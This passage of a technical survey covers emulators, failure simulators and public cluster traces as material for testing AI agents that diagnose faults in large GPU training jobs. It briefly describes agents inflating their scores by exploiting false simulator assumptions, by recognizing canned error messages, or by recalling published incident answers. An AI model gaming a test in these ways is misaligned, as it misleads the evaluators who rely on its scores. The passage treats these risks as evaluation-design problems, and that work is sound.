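The figures for Phantora differ so much that the setup probably matters as much as the design. With short inputs, the GPU has little to do, and the speed of the Python code on the CPU starts to determine the step time. Xi and colleagues attribute much of the error to Phantora leaving out this CPU time by default, but Qin and colleagues say Phantora counts it unless the user turns it off. If the comparison ran with CPU time turned off, the 64% figure reflects that setting more than the method.

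Two of PrismLLM's developers also worked on SimAI, so the team had less reason to make SimAI's result look bad. They explain that SimAI's workload description leaves out the waiting time between pipeline stages and several operations that mixture-of-experts models require. Its error on these jobs therefore doesn't apply to jobs without pipelines or experts. Qin and colleagues also found larger errors than they expected from SimAI, and suspected that its public version lacked a component for modelling NCCL.

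Nearly all of these measurements come from healthy jobs. Exceptions include the out-of-memory errors and an overheated GPU, which is described below. An emulator that reproduces a healthy job's step time to within 1% could still respond wrongly to a fault.

The emulator could also create symptoms of its own. When a single server hosted all the recorded ranks of a 128-rank group, an all-reduce of 32 GB took 267 milliseconds, compared with 178 on the real cluster, because the server's internal connections were saturated. An agent that saw this delay could reasonably report a network problem, even though the emulator had caused it. Xi and colleagues recommend spreading the recorded ranks over more servers. A tester should in any case run the healthy job first to see which delays are already there.

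### How many GPUs PrismLLM needs

According to Xi and colleagues, PrismLLM emulated an 8,192-GPU job on 32 servers, using less than 0.4% of the GPUs. The percentage appears to be a mistake, since 0.39% is 32 servers divided by 8,192 GPUs. Each server in their cluster has eight GPUs, so the emulation used 256 GPUs, or about 3% of 8,192. The abstract's claim of fewer than 1% is also wrong for this setup.

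PrismLLM can run on two servers with 16 GPUs in total, which would be 0.2% of the GPUs in an 8,192-GPU job, but emulation then takes longer. When the number of servers grew in proportion to the job, each emulation took less than 80 minutes. Emulating a 1,024-GPU job took 125 minutes with one assistant server instead of two.

Running 256 GPUs for 80 minutes uses about 341 GPU-hours, which the full cluster of 8,192 GPUs would use in two and a half minutes. PrismLLM may therefore save few or no GPU-hours on a test that needs only a few steps. Its advantage is that it doesn't take all 8,192 GPUs away from other work at once. Its accuracy at that size is unknown, because the comparisons with real jobs stop at 2,048 GPUs.

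### The overheated GPU

PrismLLM's developers used it to find a real straggler. One of their GPU servers had a cooling problem, and a GPU in it had lowered its clock to 900 MHz to prevent heat damage. This slowed the whole job from 5.63 to 6.38 seconds per step. Small health checks had missed the fault because they didn't load the server enough to overheat it.

PrismLLM ran the actual training workload on pairs of machines, and the emulated step time rose 12%, from 5.70 to 6.40 seconds, close to the 13% increase in the real job. After engineers took a GPU offline, the job returned to normal speed.

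The emulator exposed a real hardware fault. The slowdown appeared because the program was running on the overheating GPU. On a healthy server, the same emulation would have shown a normal step time. To turn this case into a test for an agent, the tester would need a faulty GPU or would have to slow down a good one on purpose.

A tester could instead lengthen one recorded rank's computations in the execution graph. The real ranks would then wait for it, much as they would wait for a hot GPU. But no machine is running the recorded rank, so an agent could establish that some rank was late but would find no temperature or clock speed to explain the delay.

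### What an agent could see and do

The three systems would give an agent different evidence. The entries for Phantora and Maya apply to an agent that works on the emulated job as it would on a real one.

| | Phantora | Maya | PrismLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Every rank | Distinct ranks only, which never wait for each other | The chosen ranks |
| Timing | Simulated, in the job's own log and a timeline | Predicted after the run | Measured on the real ranks |
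| Memory | Counted from the program's requests | Counted from the program's requests | Measured on the real ranks |
| Numerical values | Junk | Not computed | Computed on the real ranks, with recorded or invented inputs |
| Hardware readings | None for the imitated GPUs | None | Available for the real GPUs |
| After a change to the code | Run again | Run again | Record again if the order of operations changes |

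Out-of-memory errors suit all three. In the Amazon case from the first section, one pipeline stage requested hundreds of gigabytes at once. The size of such a request depends on the shapes of the arrays, which Phantora and Maya track correctly even when the arrays hold no meaningful values. An agent could change the batch size or have the program recompute some intermediate results instead of storing them, then run the job again to see whether it fits. Phantora can also estimate how much the fix slows the job. In a simulation of 64 H100 GPUs, Qin and colleagues found that recomputation saved 60% of the memory and added 15% overhead. Phantora doesn't count memory that NVIDIA's driver wastes below the level of these requests, so a job that barely fits in the emulation might still fail on a cluster.

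Stragglers need more care, because the simplest way to plant one, making a rank sleep for a second in every step, should not show up in Phantora's simulated step time. Phantora counts only the time a process spends computing on the CPU, so that crowded cores don't distort its results, and a sleeping process uses almost none. Time that a rank spends waiting for slow storage would not show up either, but a loop that keeps the CPU busy would. Maya measures elapsed time between calls, so a sleep should register there. Phantora also assumes that all GPUs are identical and keeps one stored time per kernel, so a tester would have to modify it to imitate a single slow GPU.

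Network problems are even harder to reproduce in Phantora. Its simulator divides bandwidth among large transfers without tracking individual packets, so it doesn't model how a network reacts to congestion. It also omits how communication and computation slow each other down when they overlap on one GPU. An agent could use it to investigate two groups of ranks competing for a link, but probably not a misconfigured congestion setting.

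PrismLLM offers the most realistic evidence, but only from the few ranks it runs for real. Xi and colleagues used unmodified tools on those ranks, including NVIDIA's utility for reading a GPU's state and PyTorch's profiler. The recorded ranks run no program, so they have no call stacks or logs. If the tester picks eight ranks to run for real and one of them is faulty, the agent has to search eight ranks rather than thousands, and much of the work of locating the fault is already done. A fairer test would let the agent decide which ranks to run next and count how many emulations it needs. A complete emulation takes more than an hour, so the agent could run only a few, although ranks from a job that PrismLLM has already recorded should take less time.

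Xi and colleagues name two limits. The program has to run on the type of GPU being studied, so PrismLLM can't predict how a job would behave on hardware that is not yet available. The workload must also repeat from step to step. Their example is distillation, where a model learns from one or more teacher models. If the number of active teachers changes between steps, PrismLLM can emulate only one representative case. The same limit affects many faults, because one that occurs only once in several thousand steps, or only while the job is saving a checkpoint, would probably be missing from the recording.

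## Simulators of networks, failures and repairs

Phantora, Maya and PrismLLM all run the real training program for at least some ranks. A simulator works from a description of the job instead, so it can model clusters that nobody has built and weeks of running time. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance simulators, which estimate how fast a job runs on a given network, from reliability simulators, which estimate how much time it loses to failures.

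Both kinds commonly use discrete-event simulation. The program keeps a queue of timed events and repeatedly takes the earliest one. Handling an event can add events or change those already in the queue. Suppose the queue contains a server failure at 10:00 and the end of a job at 18:00. The simulator jumps to 10:00, stops the job, and adds a restart at 10:20 and the server's return from repair at 12:00. It also moves the end of the job to 18:20, or later if the job has to redo work. Because the simulator skips the time between events, it can simulate weeks quickly. In a network simulator, a typical event is a packet's arrival at a switch, which creates another arrival further along the route.

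### Step times from a graph of the job

ASTRA-sim, an open-source performance simulator, has three layers. The workload layer reads a graph of the job's computations and communications. The system layer estimates how long each computation takes and breaks collectives into transfers between GPUs. The network layer calculates when each transfer arrives. The original version supported only a fixed set of training jobs and a few network layouts. *ASTRA-sim2.0* (2023) added support for other ways of dividing the work and a fast network model that calculates transfer time as a fixed latency plus the transfer's size divided by the bandwidth. *ASTRA-sim 3.0* (Won, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) also models the inside of the GPU and splits transfers into pieces of about 128 bytes. For more detail about the network, users can switch to ns-3, which simulates individual packets.

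The workload graphs usually come in a format called Chakra, described in *MLCommons Chakra* (Sridharan, Badea and colleagues, 2026). PyTorch can record a Chakra trace for each GPU during a real run. Each entry gives an operation's type, the shapes of its arrays, the operations it must wait for and, optionally, its start time and duration. An entry for a collective also identifies the group of ranks that take part. The trace doesn't disclose the details of the model or its training data, so a company can share it with a hardware maker.

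Chakra is less suitable as evidence for a diagnosis. It has no dedicated fields for errors, retries or log messages, although users can attach extra attributes. Sridharan and colleagues also left out the idle time between operations when they reconstructed run times from the traces, so a rank that spent ten seconds waiting for slow storage might look healthy.

In one example from Won and colleagues, eight GPUs perform a 1 MB all-reduce in a ring, with ns-3 simulating the network. The simulator's output shows that the all-reduce took 166 microseconds, that individual transfers took 11.3 to 14.6 microseconds, and that no packets were lost. The simulator can also reveal congestion. In a simulated all-gather, which gives every rank all the other ranks' data, 16 GPUs finished later when they requested data from each other than when they sent it without a request. The small requests waited behind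 large data transfers, and giving both kinds of message fair turns on the network nearly eliminated the difference. An agent could find the cause of this slowdown in the simulator because the slowdown arises entirely from the simulated traffic.

Won and colleagues used a generic GPU with round-number settings, simulated at most 128 GPUs, and did not compare the results with real hardware. But they show how much a wrong setting can matter. Collective libraries, including NVIDIA's, offer one protocol for small messages and another for large ones. On a 256 GiB-per-second link, the large-message protocol becomes faster at 512 KiB if the latency is 0.5 microseconds, but at 2 MiB if it is 5 microseconds. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) describes validation as a persistent challenge for simulators in general.

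SimAI creates its workload graph from a model description written in SimAI's own language, and simulates individual GPU kernels as well as communication. It processes events in parallel to handle larger clusters. The survey lists it and ASTRA-sim among the few simulators with a detailed network model. Even with that detail, SimAI's error averaged 77% on the mixture-of-experts jobs tested by Xi and colleagues, who attributed the error to an incomplete workload graph.

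### A degraded link

Suppose eight servers with one GPU each form a ring of 400 Gb/s links. In every step, the GPUs compute for 200 milliseconds and then all-reduce 1 GB of gradients. The all-reduce takes 14 rounds, and in each round every GPU sends 125 MB to the next GPU. A round takes 2.5 milliseconds, so the all-reduce takes 35 milliseconds and the whole step takes 235.

Now the link between servers 3 and 4 drops to 100 Gb/s. Each transfer over it takes 10 milliseconds, and the other GPUs have to wait. The all-reduce takes 140 milliseconds and the step takes 340.

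The simulator would show the same slow all-reduce on all eight ranks. It could also list the individual transfers, which take 10 milliseconds on one link and 2.5 on the other seven. An agent that sorted this list would find the slow link immediately. If the tester removed the list, the agent would have almost nothing to investigate.

A real cluster would produce much messier evidence. A damaged cable may corrupt packets, which the network adapters resend. The port's error counters rise, and the system log may record the link going down and coming back at a lower speed. If the retries keep failing, NCCL may report a communication error from the healthy server at the other end. If a transfer stalls completely, the first message may be a watchdog timeout on a rank far from the cable. Server 6 might meanwhile log a harmless storage warning, and the agent would have to decide whether it matters.

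None of this appears in a simulation unless someone has modelled it. A packet-level simulator can count lost packets, but it doesn't write NCCL's error messages. A tester could write a program that turns simulated events into log lines, but the agent would then read the tester's guess about what a bad link looks like. Software errors are even harder to simulate. Deleting one all-reduce from one rank's Chakra trace would imitate the early return from the section on faked communication, but the simulator contains neither the faulty `if` statement nor a watchdog.

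Even the size of a simulated slowdown may be wrong. Sridharan and colleagues compared collectives on 100 and 400 Gb/s networks while training a model on 32 GPUs. Depending on the type, the collectives took 1.5 to 9.7 times as long on the slower network, whereas a simulator based only on bandwidth would predict a factor of four. The two networks seem to belong to different clusters, so other differences between the clusters may have contributed.

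### Cnuas and the device layer

Some of the missing evidence comes from devices and their drivers. *Cnuas* (Janjua, O'Connell and Penica, 2026) emulates these for a whole rack. Each server is a Linux virtual machine with an emulated network adapter and one or more emulated accelerators. An emulated switch connects the adapters. The rack also has 12 emulated power supplies and battery units, which run their own firmware and report to standard management software through 56 sensors. A tester could cut the simulated mains power and ask an agent to work out from the sensors why the batteries are draining.

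Cnuas can't yet do the same for the degraded link. Janjua and colleagues have not established that Cnuas works with perfquery, a utility that reads the counters on InfiniBand network ports. The design has 16 servers, but they started only one for their recorded measurements and skipped the full test of direct memory transfers between two servers. The accelerator is also an early prototype.

Cnuas also cannot replace a performance simulator for estimating timing. It calculates an operation's duration as a fixed latency plus the time needed by the slowest resource involved, such as the processor or a link. Users can adjust the formula to match measurements from a real machine, but Janjua and colleagues supply no such measurements. They call the durations analytic estimates whose accuracy has yet to be evaluated.

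### Weeks of failures and repairs

Reliability simulators don't model packets or kernels. The smallest unit in *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), developed at the University of British Columbia and Meta, is a server. Some servers fail only at random, while others have a lasting defect and fail more often.

When a server fails, the job stops and recovers with a replacement. Warm standbys, which are spare servers already assigned to the job, can take over without the scheduler having to select servers again. Once they run out, the scheduler draws on a pool of idle servers, and then on a second pool whose servers it must take from other jobs. The failed server goes to automated repair and perhaps to manual repair. A server can come back from either kind of repair still faulty, even when the repair was reported as successful.

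AIReSim returns the total training time and the number of failures, repairs and interrupted jobs. SPARe's simulator similarly reports training time, along with the share of time in which the job is running. The two use very different settings:

| Setting | AIReSim's defaults | SPARe's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the job | 4,096 servers | 600,000 GPUs |
| Failures | 10 a day per 1,000 servers, and another 50 per 1,000 among the 15% with a lasting defect | One every 5 minutes on average |
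| Recovery | 20 minutes | 60 minutes for a full restart |
| Replacements | 16 warm standbys and two pools | None before a full restart |
| Repairs | 2 hours automated, 2 days manual | Not modelled |
| Saving a checkpoint | Not modelled | 1 minute |

Pattabiraman and colleagues found that only two settings, the recovery time and the wait for servers from other jobs, had a significant effect on training time. The effect of recovery time follows almost directly from the inputs. With 10 random failures a day per 1,000 servers, a job on 4,096 servers fails about 41 times per day of training. At 20 minutes per recovery, these failures add 13.7 hours.

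Pattabiraman and colleagues also conclude that 32 additional servers are enough, for a total of 4,160. The numbers are confusing, because 4,160 is 64 more than the job needs, not 32. The settings are hypothetical, although the researchers call the failure rates consistent with Meta's Llama 3 run. The default failure rate is more than twice the rate that Lee and colleagues take from that run. Pattabiraman and colleagues report validating AIReSim with Meta's internal failure data, but don't say how closely the results matched.

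SPARe keeps training running after GPUs fail. It uses data parallelism, but assigns each portion of the data to several groups of GPUs instead of one. Normally, only one of those groups needs to process each portion. When a group fails, the others reorder their work so that every portion still gets processed. In ordinary replication, every group always processes everything assigned to it.

Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 training steps, which would take 7.6 days with 200 groups and no failures. With failures, SPARe needed about 22 days and ordinary replication about 46. A job that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps in the time the other methods took to finish. Across three group counts, SPARe took 40 to 52% less time than replication, but this advantage depends on deliberately harsh assumptions, including the hour-long restart.

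The SPARe paper checks its simulator against its own formulas, and the amount of extra computation agrees to within 4%. It does not compare the simulator with a real cluster, but it cites earlier studies that validated the underlying toolkit, SimGrid, on other distributed programs. In the simulation, SPARe was slower than replication when there were only two copies of each portion, which the formulas did not predict. The formulas assume a constant failure rate, but in the simulation failures were more frequent soon after a restart.

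### Decisions an agent could practise

Reliability simulators are poor tests of root-cause diagnosis. A failure in AIReSim has a time, a server and a type, but no logs or code to search for a cause. The user also sets the quality of the diagnosis, by specifying how often a server is identified as the cause and how often that identification is wrong.

A tester could therefore use AIReSim after a diagnostic test to estimate how much training time an agent's errors would waste. If the agent names the right server in 80% of planted faults, for example, the tester could enter that figure. In Pattabiraman and colleagues' runs, changing the chance of a diagnosis from 60% to 100% had little effect. They suspect that their simulated cluster had so much spare capacity that most settings hardly mattered. Recovery time is a separate input, so a faster diagnosis doesn't improve the simulated result unless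 the tester also shortens the recovery time.

Choices about spares, checkpoints and restarts are a better fit, because the simulator can calculate their consequences without needing any GPUs. For checkpoints, the tester even has a reference answer. Lee and colleagues use a formula from earlier work for the interval that maximizes running time:

T = S + √(S² + 2S(F + R))

S is the time to save a checkpoint, F is the average time between failures, and R is the restart time. If saving takes 1 minute, failures occur every 180 minutes and a restart takes 20 minutes, the best interval is 1 + √(1 + 2 × 200), or about 21 minutes. If failures become twice as frequent, the best interval falls to about 16 minutes. A tester could change the failure rate halfway through a simulated run and see whether the agent notices and adjusts the interval.

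The 600,000-GPU cluster would make a harder test. The formula gives an interval of 12.4 minutes, but the next failure comes after five minutes on average, so most attempts would end before saving anything. A shorter interval would not help much, because the job would still spend an hour restarting for every five minutes of running. The test would show whether an agent recognizes that the job needs a different way to recover or just recommends the formula's 12.4 minutes.

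Tests of restart decisions could also make the agent choose between investigating a fault and removing a whole group of suspect machines, as ByteDance's operators must. AIReSim would need to be extended for this, since it removes one server per failure. Chance affects the results of all these tests, so a tester should compare the agent's choice with the alternatives over many simulated histories. Lee and colleagues used three histories, which may be too few to distinguish two similar policies.

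An agent can also do well in a simulator by exploiting an assumption that is false on a real cluster. AIReSim gives each server its own failure process, so its standard events don't include a power fault that stops an entire rack. An agent that practised there could learn to keep very few spare servers, and the first such fault on a real cluster could use them all up.

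## Public cluster traces and reliability studies as test material

Several operators have published records of real clusters, which can supply the failure rates for a reliability simulator. Testers can also try to turn these records into questions for an agent. Scheduler records list jobs and how each one ended, and reliability studies count failures by type. Logs and metrics that an agent could use to diagnose a failure are much rarer, and the public examples come from experiments on one or two GPUs.

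### Scheduler records

Microsoft Research's *philly-traces* contains scheduler records for 117,325 jobs submitted to Microsoft's Philly clusters between August and December 2017. Each entry lists a hashed user name, a final status (Pass, Killed or Failed), and the start time, end time, servers and GPUs for every attempt to run the job. Separate files give the utilization of each GPU and server once a minute. Microsoft Research provides the 6.6 GB of data as is and asks users to cite its paper.

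One of its sample jobs shows that a status of Pass doesn't rule out an earlier failure. The job started on all eight GPUs of server m47 and stopped after 74 seconds. Seven seconds later it started again on server m412, where it ran for more than two days and ended with the status Pass. The entry has no field for why the first attempt stopped, so it may have failed, or the scheduler may have moved the job for some other reason.

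Later traces are larger but contain similar information. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) analyzes SenseTime's Helios trace, which covers over three million jobs from four clusters in 2020. *MLaaS in the Wild* describes two months of work on more than 6,000 GPUs in Alibaba's PAI cluster. Alibaba's guide to the data, *cluster trace gpu v2020*, lists separate tables for jobs and their worker processes. Zhejiang Lab offers a trace from 2,000 A100 GPUs to anyone who completes a short survey. Its CC-BY 4.0 licence permits reuse with attribution.

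Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace*, a trace of language-model development, is the closest match to the jobs discussed here. It covers 880,740 jobs, of which 470,497 used GPUs, from two clusters between March and August 2023. The full release is about 80 GB, mostly utilization readings taken every 15 seconds. It includes a licence file, and the lab encourages academic use.

More recent work covers bigger or more varied systems. In a 2026 OSDI paper, Li, Yang and colleagues analyzed a six-month trace from 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba. In 2025, McKerracher, Mukherjee and colleagues introduced Fresco, which covers 20.9 million jobs over 75 months, but the jobs ran on general scientific supercomputers. They consider public operational data scarce even in scientific supercomputing, which is an older field.

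Scheduler records are well suited to simulating queues and predicting which jobs will fail, since each job's final status shows whether the prediction was right. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) uses the Alibaba trace for such predictions. Scheduler records are rarely enough, however, to determine why a job failed.

### One failed job as a test question

The Acme documentation includes a record of job dlctk696s0jbvitv, which requested 64 GPUs on eight servers of the Kalos cluster. The user submitted the job on 17 May 2023 at 11:00:58. It started at 11:01:08 and ended at 11:01:16 with the status FAILED. A tester might give an agent this record and ask why the job failed and what the user should change.

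The agent could reason that eight seconds is probably too short for a large job to begin training, so the fault most likely occurred during startup. A missing file, an invalid parallelism setting or an unreachable server would all fit. The same user submitted another 64-GPU job 27 minutes later and cancelled it 70 seconds after it started. The user may still have been trying to fix the problem, although nothing in the data links the two jobs. The agent can't narrow down the cause any further.

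| Evidence needed | What the Acme release contains |
|---|---|
| Error message and exit code | Neither |
| Command, settings and code version | Only the job type, "Other" |
| Servers used | Their number, but not their names |
| First rank to fail | Nothing |
| GPU driver errors | Nothing for this job |
| Utilization during the run | Readings by server address, which the job record lacks |
| Cause of the failure | Nothing |

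The utilization files might not help even with the server addresses, because an eight-second run can fall entirely between two readings. The tester also cannot score the agent's answer without a recorded cause.

The numbers that are present also need checking. The documentation defines a job's duration as its end time minus its start time, which is 8 seconds here. The recorded duration is 18 seconds, which includes the 10 seconds the job spent in the queue, so the recorded GPU time is 1,152 GPU-seconds instead of 512. The other sample job from Kalos has the same discrepancy, while both samples from the second cluster, Seren, match the definition.

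A tester could still use the record by asking the agent whether the evidence is sufficient to identify a cause. The correct answer would be no. Mixing such records with solvable cases would penalize an agent that always names a cause. The tester could also ask which missing item the agent would request first, but the record can't supply that item.

### Failure counts

Reliability studies classify failures, so a tester can use them to decide which faults to inject and how often. Much of this material concerns Meta. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, cites Meta's study of two research clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs, where failures became more frequent as the clusters grew. It also cites 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs.

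Other papers use different numbers for the same run. Pattabiraman and colleagues give 466 failures, 78% of them due to hardware. That is 47 more than the 419 unexpected interruptions, and the extra 47 were probably planned stops. Wan and colleagues write that a hardware failure occurred about every 2.78 hours, but this interval appears to include every interruption, whatever the cause, since 1,296 hours (54 days) divided by 466 is 2.78. If hardware caused 78%, a hardware failure occurred every 3.6 to 4 hours on average, depending on whether the percentage applies to 466 or 419. A tester who used 2.78 hours as the interval between hardware faults would inject about 30 to 40% too many.

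StepFun, a Chinese AI company, has released individual fault records as well as totals. Its *InfiniteHBD-Trace*, published in 2025, covers 400 randomly chosen GPU servers over 348 days from 30 March 2024 and lists each fault's category, start time and end time. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 584 faults.

Lablup's cluster is smaller than the one used to train Llama 3 but has newer hardware, with 504 B200 GPUs in 63 servers. Its operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days. The two clusters had similar failure rates per server per day, assuming eight GPUs per server for Llama 3.

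| Source of the count | Failures | Servers | Days | Failures per day per 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, as cited by Lablup | 419 | 2,048 | 54 | 3.8 |
| StepFun | 584 | 400 | 348 | 4.2 |
| Lablup's own cluster | 17 | 63 | 55 | 4.9 |

The agreement is partly luck, because the three counts use different definitions of failure. StepFun's includes servers that failed stress tests, while Meta's includes only interruptions to a single job. Lablup counted so few failures that its underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8. Still, all three estimates are less than half of AIReSim's default of 10 random failures. A tester could replace that default with one of these rates, or feed StepFun's actual start and end times into the simulation. Using the actual times would also preserve any tendency of faults to occur close together.

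Sources agree much less about the mix of faults. Wan and colleagues list incidents from 778,135 jobs at ByteDance over three months. CUDA errors account for 36.1%, manual restarts to change code or data for 17.3%, hangs for 9.9%, and GPU memory errors for only 0.3%. Lablup reproduces an earlier classification from ByteDance's Minder system, which covers clusters of roughly 1,500 machines. In that classification, ECC errors, which are GPU memory errors detected by the hardware's own checks, account for 38.9%. A tester who copied the Minder table would make about four in ten faults memory errors, compared with about one in 300 for the newer table.

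Both tables could be accurate. The newer one counts symptoms, and a memory fault may first appear as a CUDA error. It also includes overloaded CPUs and full disks across all kinds of jobs. A tester has to decide whether the agent will face symptoms or causes, and in which jobs, before using either table to weight planted faults.

None of these counts gives the agent anything to investigate. StepFun's individual records come closest. Its example record attributes a server's 6.7 hours out of service to a "GPU xid Error", but omits the number that identifies which NVIDIA driver error occurred. An agent would need that number to choose a fix. According to Lablup's list, XID 79 means the server has lost contact with the GPU and needs a reboot, while XID 94 is a contained memory error that only requires restarting the application.

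### Logs that an agent can read

The public collections of labelled training logs are recent and small. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters*, released GF-Bench, which has 220 short runs on two A40 GPUs. They made one rank run out of GPU memory in 60 runs and delayed one rank before every collective in another 60. The remaining 100 runs are normal. Each run includes detailed NCCL logs from both ranks.

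They used half the runs to test several detectors, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had to label each run normal or anomalous. Log parsers shorten logs by replacing the parts that vary, such as addresses and rank numbers, with placeholders. On logs parsed with Drain, a popular parser, GPT-5.4 caught all 30 stragglers but none of the 30 memory failures. On the raw logs, it caught 29 of each and raised no false alarms on 50 normal runs, but the cost rose from about 1 cent to 10 cents per run.

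A memory failure explains the difference. NCCL normally writes a line containing "Abort COMPLETE" for each rank as it shuts down. The rank that had run out of memory never reached that point, so its lines were missing. After Drain replaced the rank numbers with placeholders, GPT-5.4 no longer noticed they were missing.

GPT-5.4's good result also depended on the prompt, which contained one labelled example of each kind of run. When given written rules instead of examples, it flagged 49 of the 50 normal runs as anomalous, even from raw logs. The model's success with stragglers is harder to interpret because the logs have no timestamps, so it could not measure the delay directly. Cui and colleagues don't identify the clue it used, which could be a side effect of how they planted the fault. A tester should find that clue before treating the score as evidence that the model can recognize stragglers.

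This experiment tested detection. Because the tester also knows which rank had the fault, GF-Bench could be used for the harder task of locating it, although with two ranks a random guess would be right half the time.

*GPUAlert* (2026) covers more kinds of failure, with 474 labelled logs in 15 classes, but its test machine had only one V100 GPU. For 12 classes, the logs come from faults planted in a real training loop. The other three are CUDA memory exhaustion, NCCL errors and jobs killed by the operating system for using too much memory. The machine could not reproduce these faithfully, so their logs are synthetic and based on known error messages. An agent could therefore score well on the NCCL class by recognizing the messages, without being able to compare ranks to find the source. Another 24 logs come from public issue trackers.

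*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Mars, a collection of source code, logs and metrics from real language-model jobs on the researchers' own cluster. These are the main items missing from the Acme record. Mars would suit diagnosis far better than a scheduler trace, provided that outsiders can obtain it and someone has established what caused the failures.

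### L4 and its private logs

The most detailed evaluation of log-based diagnosis for large jobs uses data that outsiders can't reuse. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 failures on the platform of an unnamed cloud company between May 2023 and April 2024. The jobs used 941 accelerators on average and left 16.9 GB of logs per failure. Engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose each failure.

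In the study, training logs alone were enough to diagnose 53.9% of failures. Another 36% also required other data, such as network packet loss or GPU utilization, and the logs did not help at all with the remaining 10.1%. A recorded test that supplied only logs would therefore give an agent enough evidence to diagnose just over half of these failures.

L4, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, narrows down the logs in several steps:

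1. It parses the logs with Drain and discards events that often appear in successful jobs with similar settings.
2. It counts the remaining events on each server and looks for servers whose counts differ from the rest. Healthy servers do nearly identical work, so their logs should be similar.
3. It compares the sequence of events in each training iteration with the preceding ten, and flags an iteration that differs sharply.
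4. It gives engineers the suspicious events, servers and iterations, and they determine the cause.

L4 uses Drain, the parser that caused problems in GF-Bench, but counts events separately for each server. It can therefore detect that one server lacks an event even after Drain has removed identifying numbers from the text. Cui and colleagues instead joined the logs of both ranks into one sequence. The loss of information depends on both the parser and how its output is organized.

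In one case, a job on 4,096 accelerators failed after 20 hours and left 71 GB of logs. L4 picked out eight of the 1,024 servers. Engineers inspected them and found a faulty accelerator in one. The other seven had communicated directly with that server and logged related errors. The case would be a good test of whether an agent can separate the source of a failure from its neighbours, but the published account contains only one log message.

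Jiang and colleagues tested L4 on 100 of the 428 failures. They used the engineers' diagnostic records to mark the log events that pointed to each failure. L4 found 98.2% of the marked events, and 78.6% of the events it flagged were correct. Three existing log detectors did much worse. In the 42 jobs with a hardware fault in a specific component, L4 ranked the faulty server first 65.8% of the time and in its top eight 91.2% of the time. Picking the server with the earliest error was right 47.3% of the time.

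These results are useful evidence that comparing servers works, but they probably favour L4. The team developed its method after studying the same set of failures. The marked events are also ones that engineers noticed in the logs, so a valid clue they missed would count as an error by L4. If the sample resembles the full study, about ten of the 100 jobs had no helpful log events. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they scored such jobs.

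Outsiders can't resolve these questions because the paper doesn't announce a release of the logs. They can apply L4's method to their own data, but a new agent's score there would not be comparable with L4's published results. The paper also describes hardware faults as the most common cause in one place and user faults as the "predominant cause" in another, and readers can't check which is more common because the shares of different causes are confidential.

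### Who decided the cause

Every label in a recorded incident comes from a person or program with limited information. In Acme, the scheduler's status separates jobs that ended in an error from those a user cancelled. If a user cancelled a hung job, it would be marked CANCELLED, and a tester who selected only failed jobs would miss the hang.

Lablup relies mostly on XID errors, which cover 10 of its 17 failures. A network adapter that disappears or a connection that drops to a lower speed produces no XID. Operators at Lablup's cluster noticed slow servers only when training speed differed between sessions, because they had no measurements for individual iterations. They also removed servers from use as a precaution, so an excluded server was not necessarily defective. StepFun's largest category after GPU faults is "Unknown Error", at 24.66%. A tester could leave those cases out, but the remaining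 ones would probably be easier than average.

ByteDance often assigns causes by elimination, based on whether a restart or a code rollback got the job running again. Restarts resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 very large jobs, and rollbacks resolved 9.2%. Either can appear to work when an intermittent hardware fault doesn't recur, so engineers may blame sound code after a rollback. An agent that correctly suspected a faulty GPU would then lose points if it were graded against their diagnosis.

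L4's labels went through a more careful process. Five engineers and doctoral students independently classified all 428 failures and almost always agreed, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.95. However, they worked from the original engineers' reports, and would have agreed just as closely if a report contained a convincing but mistaken diagnosis. The most trustworthy incidents for a test are those in which someone repaired the suspected component and confirmed that the failure stopped, preferably more than once.

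### Anonymization, age and published answers

Companies usually remove sensitive information before releasing a trace, and some of it is useful for diagnosis. StepFun replaces server names with random identifiers and dates with the number of days since the first event. A tester can still see that one server failed repeatedly, but can't tell whether it shared a rack or switch with another. The Philly trace includes server names, so a tester can match a job to its GPU readings, but the trace has no program logs. Operators seldom publish error messages, perhaps because they often contain file paths and model settings.

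Old records also describe old hardware and workloads. The analysis of Helios already questioned whether the 2017 Philly trace still represented workloads in 2020. Acme's clusters used A100s, two generations before Lablup's B200s. Faults in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, make up 29.4% of Lablup's failures but only 1.7% in the Minder table. A test based on older statistics could therefore almost leave out a fault that now interrupts real jobs. The difference doesn't prove that NVLink has become less reliable, because Lablup's share represents five events and the two systems detect faults differently.

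The size of the recorded cluster also matters. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. A recording from the full cluster can capture such a problem, which is an advantage over the two-GPU logs in GF-Bench.

A language model's training data may also include published incidents. Microsoft's page for its Philly study lists the data under June 2020, and Hu, Sun and Zhang (2024) published an article about Acme in March 2024. The risk that a model recalls the answer is small for scheduler records, since they don't contain the cause of a failure. It is much greater for the issue-tracker logs in GPUAlert, where a discussion of the error may include the solution, and for diaries that training teams have published.

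Knowing general failure statistics can also inflate an agent's score. Wan and colleagues report causes for 26 hangs, 4 NaN incidents and 62 illegal memory accesses at ByteDance. Infrastructure caused 21 of the hangs and 3 of the NaN incidents, while user code caused 41 of the illegal memory accesses. An agent that remembered only the more common cause of each symptom would choose correctly between infrastructure and user code in 65 of these 92 cases, or 71%, without reading a log.

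A tester can measure how much an agent relies on prior knowledge by asking it to diagnose a failure from the symptom alone, then again with the full evidence. If the score barely improves, the test mostly measures memory and guessing. Changing server names and dates makes an incident harder to recognize, but the model still knows the typical causes. Incidents that happened after the model's training cutoff are safer, as long as the tester keeps both the logs and the answers private.

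## Fixed records versus environments the agent can probe

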